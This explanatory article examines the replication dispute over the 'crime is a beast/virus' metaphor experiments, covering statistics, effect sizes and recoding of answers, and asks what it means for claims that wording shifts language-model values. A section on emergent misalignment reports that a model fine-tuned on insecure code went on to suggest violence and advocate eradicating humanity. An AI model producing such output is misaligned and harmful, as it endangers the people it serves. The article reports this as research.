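# What the replication record on metaphor framing teaches about claims that wording shifts model values

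## What is metaphor framing, and why is it cited in claims about language models?

Metaphor framing is the practice of describing an issue in terms of something else that suggests how to think about it. A newspaper can call a rise in burglaries a wave, a plague or an assault, and each word suggests a different response. Psychologists and communication researchers study whether such descriptions change what people believe and which policies they support. The best-known experiments are in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), which described crime as a "beast" to some readers and a "virus" to others and reported that the two groups proposed different remedies. Later studies disputed the result, but researchers who work on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, still cite it when they argue that wording changes how a model behaves.

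### Metaphors and frames

A metaphor describes one subject, the target, in words taken from another, usually more concrete subject, the source. In "crime is a virus", crime is the target and the virus is the source. A metaphor highlights some features of the target and hides others. This one highlights that crime may spread from person to person, but hides criminals' motives and the possibility of deterring them with prison. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives two examples from economics. "Economic storm" treats a downturn as weather, which nobody controls, while "debt virus" treats it as a disease, which a government might cure.

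Most of this research draws on the theory in George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They defined metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another", and their recurring example is ARGUMENT IS WAR. English speakers attack a position, defend a claim, gain ground and shoot down objections. Lakoff and Johnson held that people not only talk about arguments this way but also partly conduct them as battles, with opponents, strategies and winners. They suggested that people in a culture that treated argument as a dance would argue so differently that an outsider might not recognise it as arguing. Their general thesis is that most ordinary concepts have a metaphorical structure, and that metaphors in speech reflect that structure.

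Lakoff and Johnson drew this conclusion mainly from linguistic evidence, which shows how people talk but not whether they think in the same terms. A speaker who says "he shot down my argument" may be thinking of combat or may have learned a fixed phrase. An experiment can help distinguish these possibilities by holding the facts constant and varying the metaphor. If metaphors guide reasoning, readers should move toward the conclusion that the metaphor suggests. But the experiment tests something narrower than the theory. Lakoff and Johnson could be right about where a reader's idea of crime came from, even if one sentence comparing crime to a virus might not change an idea that took shape over decades.

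A text can convey a metaphor without using metaphorical words. Brugman and colleagues point out that election coverage focused on who leads in the polls presents the election as a race, even if no journalist writes "neck and neck". Anyone who wants to count or remove the metaphors in a text therefore has to decide first whether to look for words or for ideas.

The term "framing" also covers a different kind of experiment. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms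 of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so a consistent chooser should give the same answer to both versions.

Researchers call such pairs equivalence frames. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, contrasts them with emphasis frames, which direct attention to different aspects of an issue, and classes metaphorical frames as emphasis frames. "Crime is a beast" and "crime is a virus" do not state the same fact. A reader of the virus version may reasonably infer that the writer thinks crime spreads by contact and has treatable causes. If that reader then prefers youth programmes to longer sentences, the preference reflects this inference and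 is not inconsistent. Equivalence frames can also imply more than they state, so the two types are not sharply separated. Brugman notes that a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, without mentioning the third who oppose it, may be signalling approval.

Both traditions measure a framing effect, the difference in answers between groups that receive the same facts in different wording. The passage or prompt whose wording varies is the stimulus text. A good design also includes a neutral control, a version without a metaphor. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a difference between readers of the beast and virus versions comes from the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor, or both.

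### Reading the statistics

Suppose 100 people read a report that describes crime as a beast, and another 100 read a version that describes it as a virus. If 60 people in the beast group and 50 in the virus group ask for more policing, the framing effect is 10 percentage points.

Two groups of 100 people will rarely give identical answers even when they read identical texts, so a gap like this could be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. Here it is about 0.16, which researchers would call "not statistically significant" because it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the p-value falls below 0.01, even though the effect is the same size. Because a p-value depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, it is a poor guide to whether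 an effect is big enough to care about.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. If the true effect is 10 points, a study with 100 people per group has only about 30% power. It would need roughly 390 per group to reach 80%, a common target. The smaller study will usually miss the 10-point effect. If it does find the effect, the published result will overstate it, because with 100 people per group only gaps of about 14 points or more count as significant.

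In a direct replication, researchers repeat an experiment with new participants and keep the materials, questions and analysis as close to the original as they can. If the replication fails, the original result may have been luck, but the replication may also have had too little statistical power, or the new participants may have differed from the old. A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, makes a failure easier to interpret. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 24 points in the expected one, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people interpret these statistics, respondents who see intervals are less likely to say outright that an effect is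 present or absent, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

Percentage points work when everyone picks from the same few options. To compare studies with different kinds of answers, researchers use standardised effect sizes. The cut-offs in the table are rules of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen.

| Effect size | What it measures | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
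| Cohen's d | Difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cohen's w | How far the counts in a set of categories depart from the counts expected if wording had no effect; w = √(χ²/N) for N people | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Correlation r | How closely two variables move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

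If beast readers rate a policing policy 4.3 on average on a seven-point scale and virus readers rate it 4.0, the difference is 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.2. In the example with 200 people, χ² (the usual measure of the gap between observed and expected counts) is about 2, so w is about 0.1, and r is the same size. Ten percentage points is a small effect by Cohen's standard. The 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found corresponds to a w of about 0.5.

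### Prompts, training and misalignment

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by pre-training the model on huge amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a prompt as an input that the system processes to generate an output. It defines fine-tuning as further training on additional data, to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful in general. A prompt doesn't change the parameters, and its influence ordinarily ends with the conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes them and so affects every later conversation with that version of the model. Training a model once from start to finish is called a training run. Because training involves random choices, two runs on the same texts can produce models that behave differently.

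Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. They do not specify whether the values that count are those of the developer, the user or society.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in many areas after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trace the idea to an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. In response to prompts unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Domingues and colleagues apply the term only when the harmful content lies outside the training area and does not come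 from a general loss of ability. For example, they would not apply it to a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice.

Most studies use a second language model to grade the answers, and the reported rates vary with the grader, the questions and the cut-off score. Researchers also disagree about the cause. One group thinks that fine-tuning strengthens a latent villainous persona in the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject that account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a prompt drew more harmful answers the closer it was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

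### Three claims that often run together

"Framing changes a model's values" can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The prompt claim is that the wording of a prompt changes the model's answer. To test it, a researcher gives one model two versions of a question, keeping its parameters fixed, and compares the replies.

The training claim is that the wording of training data changes a model's later behaviour. To test it, a researcher fine-tunes copies of a model on texts that differ in wording, then gives all the copies the same prompts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the insecure-code experiment, the broad misbehaviour did not arise when the training data framed the insecure code as educational. Because the comparison is between trained models, a study with one training run per condition has only one model per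 condition, even if it collects ten thousand answers.

The value claim is that a change in prompts or training data alters what the model values. Here, a value means a disposition to rank outcomes that holds across wordings, tasks and contexts, so the value claim needs stronger evidence than the prompt claim. If a model recommends prison when the prompt calls crime a beast and schools when it calls crime a virus, the difference is good evidence for the prompt claim. But it is also a reason to doubt that either answer expressed a value, since a value should hold under both wordings. Training studies can better support the value claim, because fine-tuning can leave a lasting change. Yet a fine-tuned model that gives worse advice might have come to rank outcomes differently, picked up a style of answer, or lost competence.

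### From the crime experiments to models

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) open their abstract by stating that metaphors influence human decisions. Their first figure shows the beast and virus framings of crime side by side for people and for a language model. They reason that models learn from text full of metaphors and may have inherited this influence. They then test whether metaphors in training data help misalignment spread from one subject to another. They cite the 2011 crime paper and a 2013 sequel by the same two psychologists, but none of the failed replications.

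Thibodeau and Boroditsky varied one short crime report that each participant read once, which resembles a test of the prompt claim. Hu and colleagues mostly test the training claim. So even if the crime experiments replicate, Hu and colleagues can draw a hypothesis from them, but their conclusion has to rest on their own data.

Even a secure effect in people would not automatically carry over to language models, because their training data very likely included descriptions of the experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters. It measured the share choosing the certain option in the lives-saved version minus the share in the lives-lost version, a difference of about 0.50 in people. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the difference was 0.02,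 because the model took the certain option almost every time in both versions. When the prompt named the study as a framing experiment, the difference was 0.62. It rose to 0.79 on an invented scenario, so the model was not just reciting the textbook percentages. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produced that. These figures come from one model and one pair of scenarios, but they are enough to make a human-looking result in a model ambiguous. A hundred replies from one model also vary much less than the replies of a hundred people, and a small p-value computed from them is evidence about that model only.

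By the same reasoning, if the beast and virus texts had no effect on human readers, we would learn almost nothing about a program whose parameters change with every batch of training text. We would learn that one metaphor adds little to what adults already believe about crime. Bose's other tests show how far models and people can diverge in either direction. People tend to persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, but the model showed practically no such tendency in any condition. People also shift their estimates toward an arbitrary number they have just seen, by about half the distance on the standard index. For invented quantities, the model moved nearly the whole way, which may have been sensible because the prompt gave it no other information.

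## What did the original crime experiments find?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky first ran a norming study, which checks how people understand an experiment's materials. They asked 28 people online to imagine a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on one, and to say what the city should do. For the virus, people wanted to trace the source, teach residents to protect themselves and stop the spread. For the beast, they wanted to hunt it down and then kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky predicted that people would apply the same approaches to crime. Readers told that crime is a virus would look for root causes and favour social reform, while readers told that it is a beast would want criminals caught and jailed.

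### Proposing a solution

In the first of the five 2011 experiments, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read a version that opened with "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later described crime as lurking in every neighbourhood. The other half read a version that described crime as a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same statistics. Reported crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote down what Addison needed to do to reduce crime.

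Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers. More police, harsher penalties and new jails counted as enforcement. Investigating causes, fixing the economy and improving schools counted as reform. A mixed answer counted toward whichever side had more suggestions, or was split evenly if the two sides had the same number. The coders set aside 30 answers that contained no suggestion. Of the rest, 74% favoured enforcement in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. The difference is a small-to-medium effect, with a Cohen's w of about 0.18.

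In the second experiment, the psychologists used two versions of the report that differed by only one word. One began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". Both then described a once healthy city whose defences had weakened. The psychologists recruited 347 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 253 who lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Enforcement made up 71% of answers in the beast group and 54% in the virus group.

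In nearly a third of these answers, people asked only for more police, which is ambiguous because police officers also deter crime and work with young people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had therefore included a question about the role of a police officer in Addison, and used the replies to re-sort the police-only answers. The share of answers coded as enforcement fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group, so the gap grew from 17 to 22 points. They had planned this step, and it is a sensible way to find out what people meant. Still, the size of the effect depends on how the answers are coded.

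The fourth experiment tested whether a metaphor affects only which solution comes to mind first. It gave 185 new participants the one-word text and a list of four things they could investigate for the city: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police force, or the prisons. Most people in both groups chose schools or the economy, but 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that metaphors also steer people towards information that confirms the metaphor. That conclusion assumes that people who want to investigate the police want more policing, but some may suspect that the police are the problem.

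### Choosing the best policy

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, asked people to choose policies instead. To check first whether people could see what the metaphors implied, they gave 226 participants the report without a metaphor and told them that two city officials disagreed, one calling crime a virus and the other a beast. Participants then guessed which of four programmes each official supported. 87% matched the beast official with an enforcement programme, and 40% matched the virus official with one. People evidently see a difference when the metaphors are presented side by side, though the virus points less clearly to one kind of policy. This check did not test whether the metaphors changed participants' own views.

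In the other three experiments, with 415, 171 and 353 participants, each person read one version of the one-word text and picked the best programme from a list. The options were more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform with after-school programmes, or welfare and jobs. The last two experiments added a fifth option, neighbourhood watches and community outreach. A separate group of 35 people had rated the options from 0 (purely reform) to 100 (purely enforcement). Patrols averaged 87 and prison 85. Neighbourhood watches averaged 59, slightly above the midpoint, so the psychologists coded them as enforcement.

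Enforcement was more popular in the beast group in all three experiments, by 10, 13 and 11 points. When the results were pooled, 42% of the beast group favored enforcement, compared with 31% of the other group, an effect size (w) of about 0.12. The effect still appeared when people could compare policies, but it was smaller than in 2011.

| Experiment | Answers analysed | Task | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus | Gap in points |
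|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, no. 1 | 455 | Propose a solution; metaphor in several phrases | 74% | 56% | 17 |
| 2011, no. 2 | 246 | Propose a solution; metaphor in one word | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2011, no. 3 | 220 | Name a synonym, then read a report without the word | 64% | 65% | −1 |
| 2011, no. 4 | 178 | Choose an issue to investigate; metaphor first | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| 2011, no. 5 | 172 | Choose an issue to investigate; metaphor last | 31% | 36% | −5 |
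| 2013, nos. 2–4 | 939 | Choose the best policy; metaphor in one word | 42% | 31% | 11 |

*Gaps come from unrounded figures where the counts are available, and the figures for 2011, no. 2 use the original answer coding.*

The overall popularity of enforcement varied far more than the gap between frames. It was 19% in the first of the three policy-choice experiments, 76% in the next and 39% in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed to the added neighbourhood-watch option and to more conservative participants in the later two. Neither explains the drop from 76% to 39%, since both of those experiments offered the same five options. However, participants dragged options into a box in one and reordered a list in the other. Random assignment protects the comparison between beast and virus readers within an experiment, but not the comparisons between experiments that the arguments from the two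 null results depend on.

### What the null results were meant to prove

The third experiment of 2011 tested whether the word "beast" influences people simply by making them think of hunting and cages, even when it does not describe crime. Participants named a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read the report, which now began "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". Almost everyone gave a synonym, most often "animal" or "disease", but the two groups favoured enforcement equally. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the word affects readers only when it is a metaphor for crime, which they use to organise what they know about the city.

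The fifth experiment again asked people to choose an issue to investigate, but put the metaphor in the last sentence of the report. If the metaphor only called up a ready-made set of ideas, it should have worked best there, because readers had just seen it. It had no detectable effect. The psychologists inferred that an early metaphor changes how people interpret what follows, so that "weakened defences" means one thing in a story about a virus and another in a story about a beast. They also used this result to defend the third experiment, in which the synonym task came some time before the question about crime. The fifth experiment suggested that distance from the question alone does not make a word ineffective.

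Both arguments need more than a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another. In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily account for it. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise researchers to test the difference itself. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, a survey of 520 neuroscience articles found that about half of those whose design called for such a test compared significance levels instead.

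Thibodeau and Boroditsky avoided this mistake by comparing the synonym experiment with the one-word experiment, and the late metaphor with the early one. Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level, but the evidence is thin. From the published counts, the gap between frames was about 18 points larger with the metaphor than with the synonym task, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 35 points. The difference between early and late placement was about 23 points, with an interval from 3 to 42. The null results also don't rule out a modest effect. The synonym data are compatible with a gap of up to 12 points in the expected direction, which is about the size of the gap the metaphor produced in 2013.

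The participants in these experiments also came in separate batches, so some unnoticed difference between the batches could have contributed to the result. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend sampling the groups at the same time and assigning people to them at random. Here, that would have meant randomly assigning participants to early or late metaphors within one experiment. The two null results make the psychologists' account of how metaphors work more plausible, but they don't establish it.

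### Did the metaphor work without people noticing?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky called the influence covert, meaning that readers do not recognise it. In 2011 they asked participants which part of the crime report had influenced them most. Most of the students underlined the statistics, and only 3% picked the metaphor. In the three online experiments that used a metaphor, between 7% and 15% of participants picked it. Stanford's press release, *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting* (2011), quotes Boroditsky as saying that people believe they decide by numbers but are "really being swayed by metaphors".

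Those answers may have been more accurate than the quotation suggests. The gap was 17 points, so most readers would probably have given the same kind of answer under either metaphor, and the statistics may really have mattered most to them. The question also asked only for the most influential part, so a reader who gave the metaphor some weight but the murder rate more would have looked unaware of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves raised another possibility in 2013, that people cite statistics to seem rational.

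The psychologists therefore switched to a memory test in the last two experiments of 2013. After choosing a policy, participants saw the opening sentence with a blank where "beast" or "virus" had been. Of 524 people, 246 filled in the right word or something close to it. The psychologists counted an answer as congruent if it was enforcement after "beast" or reform after "virus". If the metaphor had no effect, about 50% of answers would be congruent. With equal groups, 55% would mean that people chose enforcement roughly 10 points more often after "beast" than after "virus". Answers were congruent for 54% of those who remembered the metaphor and 56% of those who had forgotten it.

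This is some evidence that people needn't remember a metaphor to be affected by it, but weaker evidence that memory makes no difference. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 8 or 9 points either side of the estimate, which is wider than the whole effect being divided between the two groups. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) provides better evidence, from 1,123 people in three experiments, and again found no sign that those who remembered the metaphor followed it more. But people who forget a word a few minutes later may still have noticed it at the time. A reader can notice "beast", form an impression of violent criminals, and keep that impression after forgetting the word.

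### Was the effect larger than the party divide?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote in the abstract of their 2011 paper that a single metaphor can produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. In their four online experiments, enforcement made up 48% of Republicans' answers and 40% of everyone else's, a gap of 8 points. They compared this gap with shifts of 18 to 22 points between the beast and virus groups.

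The comparison favours the metaphor because the party gap comes from all four online experiments, while the metaphor's figures come only from the two in which it worked. The 22 points also depend on re-sorting the police answers; before that, the gap in that experiment was 17 points. Under the original coding, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 29 points in the one-word experiment and from about 4 to 31 in the experiment on what to investigate, so neither experiment alone rules out an effect as small as 8 points.

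Thibodeau and Boroditsky also fitted a statistical model to those two experiments. Adding the metaphor significantly improved the model's predictions, while adding party did not. They took this as support for the claim, but here they compared significance levels without testing the difference between the two effects. Only 85 of the 431 participants in those experiments were Republicans, too few to measure the party gap precisely.

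The best-known comparison from the 2011 paper, that the metaphor affected choices more than party did, doesn't hold in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later figures. In the 2013 experiments, Republicans chose enforcement 55% of the time, Independents 33% and Democrats 32%, so the party gap was about twice the 11-point gap between frames. In their 2015 paper, they put the party gap at 10 to 20 points and the effect of the metaphor at 5 to 7.

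Stanford's press release said the effect held regardless of "political persuasion", but the paper reports the opposite. In the two experiments where the one-word metaphor worked, 63% of answers from Democrats and Independents matched the metaphor, against 49% from Republicans, which is what one would expect if it had no effect on them. The release also gave the percentages from the one-word experiment as if they came from the 485 students, who were in a different experiment.

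### What the design left open

None of the experiments included a neutral control, so the direction of each metaphor's effect is uncertain. Both could have raised support for enforcement, with "beast" raising it more than "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky used the synonym experiment as a rough baseline. After re-sorting the police answers, they found that support for enforcement in that experiment was about 50%, between the 37% and 59% in the one-word experiment, and concluded that both metaphors had influenced people. But the baseline participants were a different group, and all of them had just been thinking about a beast or a virus.

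In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the original experiments had no control without a metaphor. Their follow-up, which failed to find the effect, added a version that began "Crime is a problem". Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that no such version is neutral. In a norming study, people rated how severe each description made crime seem, and "problem" averaged 58 out of 100, against 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". They are right that removing the metaphor can also change how severe crime seems, and that random assignment is enough to show that the "beast" and "virus" versions had different effects. But a claim about how metaphors affect people's opinions needs a comparison with ordinary language, and an imperfect control with known differences is more informative than none.

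Steen and colleagues also questioned whether a single word produced the effect. The text used in every experiment after the first describes Addison as having been "in good shape", with no "obvious vulnerabilities", until its defence systems weakened and it "succumbed" to crime. These metaphors suit an animal attack as well as an infection. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later wrote that they had written the text this way so that readers could interpret its details differently under each frame. Changing one word did change the answers, but the surrounding passage was designed to amplify that word's effect. Students in the first experiment read a text with almost none of this language, and their answers differed between frames by a similar amount, though their version stated the beast or virus metaphor more than once.

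Together, the two papers tested one pair of metaphors in two closely related reports about one fictional city. Recruiting more readers makes the estimate for those reports more precise, but it can't show whether a different metaphor for crime, or any metaphor for taxes or immigration, would have a similar effect. The 2011 paper's conclusion, however, is about metaphors in general.

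## Why did the effect vanish in 2014, and did recoding the answers bring it back?

Between April 2013 and August 2014, Steen and colleagues at VU University Amsterdam ran the policy-choice version of the crime experiment four times. Each time, people who read that crime was a beast chose the same kinds of policy as people who read that it was a virus. In 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the data did show the effect, but an outdated rule for classifying one of the five answers had hidden it.

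### Four experiments without a frame effect

Participants read the one-word crime report, which called crime a beast, a virus or, in the control version, a problem. Half of each group read the original wording, and the other half read a text without the metaphors that follow the opening sentence. For example, the original described a city "in good shape, with no obvious vulnerabilities" that later "succumbed" to crime, while the other text described a city "secure, with no risks of decline" where crime "increased at an alarming rate". Steen and colleagues expected the frames to have a stronger effect in the original text, where the later phrases could keep the beast or the virus in a reader's mind. They expected readers of the problem version to fall between the other two groups.

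The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants and was set in Almere, a real town, because Dutch readers would have known that no unfamiliar city had so much crime. The second had 259 American participants and was set in Addison again. In both, people ranked the five policies before reading, as remedies for crime in their country's top ten cities, and again afterwards, as remedies for crime in Almere or Addison. The third experiment, with 252 Americans, left out the first ranking because it might have influenced the second. The fourth repeated the third with 1,026 people.

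Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies were enforcement policies. They used the 2013 paper's coding, which counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for beast readers, 1.09 for virus readers and 1.10 for problem readers. Removing the supporting metaphors made no detectable difference. First choices were also similar across the groups. Among people who read the original wording, 52% of beast readers put an enforcement policy first, compared with 58% of virus readers and 56% of problem readers.

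Opinions did change between the two rankings. In the Dutch experiment, the share of people who ranked enforcement first rose from 58% before reading to 80% afterwards, and in the American one from 34% to 58%. The rise was similar under all three frames. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement, no matter how the text describes it.

That is plausible, but the first ranking was about big cities in general, and the second was about one city where crime had just surged. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that a sudden outbreak may call for police more than for schools, whatever the wording. No group read an unrelated text between the two rankings, so the design can't separate the effect of reading about crime from the effect of being asked twice. The rise also depends on counting neighbourhood watches as enforcement. Some of the people who moved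 may have chosen that option rather than more patrols or longer sentences.

### Sample size, scoring and controls

Steen and colleagues themselves worried about statistical power. They calculated it using Cohen's f, which measures how spread out the group averages are (0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium). Each of their first three experiments had about 95% power to detect a medium effect, but only 27% or 28% power to detect a small one. They needed at least 967 people to detect a small effect with 80% power, so they ran a fourth experiment.

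Thibodeau and Boroditsky agreed that the first three experiments were too small, with as few as 36 people in a group, and suspected that the fourth was too. Only 350 of its 1,026 participants read the original text with "beast" or "virus" in it. If the true gap were 11 points, as in 2013, a comparison of 350 people would reach significance a little under 60% of the time, so the objection has some force. But when Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a new experiment in reply, they calculated from a power analysis that they needed 150 to 200 people per frame. Steen and colleagues had 178 and 172, so their fourth experiment was large enough by that standard.

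Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to how Steen and colleagues scored the answers. They argued that people think hardest about their first choice, and that a score with only three possible values calls for methods designed for categories, not averages. Both points are reasonable, but they can't explain the missing effect. Steen and colleagues had also analysed first choices alone with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and still found no effect.

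Thibodeau and Boroditsky rejected both "problem" and "horrific problem" as neutral controls. People rated "horrific problem" 81 out of 100 for severity, level with "beast" and "virus", but found it a much more conventional way to talk about crime. It would still have been a useful control because it matched the metaphors on severity, but they never tested it in an experiment. They also warned that people who gave a ranking before reading the text might stick to their first answer, or change it because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Steen and colleagues' third and fourth experiments had no such ranking. Neither complaint affects the main result, since Steen and colleagues could compare "beast" readers with "virus" readers directly, without any control.

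### The neighbourhood watch option

The objection that changed the result concerned a single policy, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach", which combines two measures. A neighborhood watch looks out for criminals, while outreach could mean almost any kind of help. Of the 350 people in the fourth experiment, 108 made this policy their first choice, more than chose any other.

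The old coding classed neighbourhood watches as enforcement based on 35 raters from 2011, whose average of 58.7 put the policy only just on that side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had noted in 2013 that it might be "a more balanced approach". In December 2014, after finding an unexpected pattern in Steen and colleagues' public data, they asked 242 new people to rate the policies. The average for neighbourhood watches was now 36.7, on the reform side, while the ratings of the other four policies barely changed. The same people also matched one policy to each metaphor, and they chose neighbourhood watches for the virus more often than for the beast.

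Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that public opinion had shifted. The financial crisis had passed its peak, and incidents involving race and policing had been major news in 2013 and 2014. Another difference is that the 2014 raters had matched policies to "beast" and "virus" just before using the scale, whereas the 2013 paper mentions no such task for the earlier group. The 2011 average was also imprecise, with only 35 raters and a 95% interval from about 50 to 68, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 22 points. Whatever the cause, people in 2014 did not see this policy as enforcement, and Steen and colleagues had collected their largest sample that year.

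Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment with 526 people, using the original text and all five policies. They combined the data with those from the 350 people in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment.

| First choice | 2011 rating | 2014 rating | Beast readers (423) | Virus readers (453) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 87 | 87 | 28% | 24% | +5 |
| Longer prison sentences | 85 | 87 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
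| Neighbourhood watches and outreach | 59 | 37 | 20% | 32% | −11 |
| Welfare and jobs | 21 | 15 | 24% | 18% | +6 |
| Education and after-school programmes | 17 | 15 | 22% | 21% | +1 |

*Ratings run from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). Gaps are beast minus virus, from unrounded figures.*

Beast readers and virus readers chose differently in a test across all five options (p = 0.003, effect size w = 0.14), which doesn't require deciding which policies count as enforcement. Most of the difference comes from neighbourhood watches. When the two samples are separated again using the published totals, 25% of beast readers and 37% of virus readers chose neighbourhood watches in Steen and colleagues' data, and 17% and 28% did in the new experiment. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore found a pattern in another team's data and then again in their own, which is the best evidence in their reply that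 changing one word changed people's answers.

It is harder to tell whether the metaphor changed the answers in the predicted direction, because that depends on how neighbourhood watches are coded. The z in the next table is the gap divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 0.05 level.

| Treatment of neighbourhood watches | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus | Gap in points | z | p |
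|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (2011 ratings) | 230 of 423 (54.4%) | 277 of 453 (61.1%) | −6.8 | −2.0 | 0.04 |
| Reform (2014 ratings) | 144 of 423 (34.0%) | 134 of 453 (29.6%) | +4.5 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Left out | 144 of 337 (42.7%) | 134 of 310 (43.2%) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.90 |

*Calculated from the published counts.*

Under the old coding, readers who saw "virus" wanted more enforcement than those who saw "beast", the opposite of what was predicted. Under the new coding, the gap is in the predicted direction, but it is less than half the size of the 2013 gap and could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 1,700 people per frame to detect a true gap of 4.5 points with 80% power.

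Leaving out everyone who chose the disputed option removes the gap. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already run this check on their 2013 data, and the effect remained. The check is imperfect because the frame influenced who chose that option, and therefore who was left out. Still, it shows how much the later result depends on that one policy.

It is better to score each choice by its average rating than to sort the policies into two categories. With the 2014 ratings, beast readers average 44.0 and virus readers 43.2 on the 100-point scale, a difference well within chance. With the 2011 ratings, the averages are 50.2 and 51.5, again no real difference. More virus readers than beast readers chose neighbourhood watches, but fewer chose patrols, at one end of the scale, or welfare and jobs, at the other, so the averages hardly differed. The reversal and the recovery both come from dividing the scale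 in two and moving neighbourhood watches, a popular option near the middle, from one side to the other.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky could answer that their theory was not only about this scale. They wrote that what matters is whether a policy fits what the metaphor implies, and their raters did connect neighbourhood watches with the virus. But the raters connected welfare and jobs with the virus at least as strongly, and people who read the virus metaphor chose welfare and jobs less often than people who read the beast metaphor.

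### Where the significant result came from

Thibodeau and Boroditsky nevertheless reported a significant effect under the new coding (p = 0.041), using a logistic regression that also adjusted for people's backgrounds. Party affiliation, for example, predicts opinions about crime, so adjusting for it can make the estimate of the metaphor's effect more precise.

But they did not choose one model in advance. They began with one that included the frame, reading time, party, age, sex and education, plus interactions between the frame and each of the others. An interaction allows the effect of the frame to differ, for example, between women and men. They then used stepwise selection, a computer procedure that added and removed terms, searching for the best score on the AIC, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra term.

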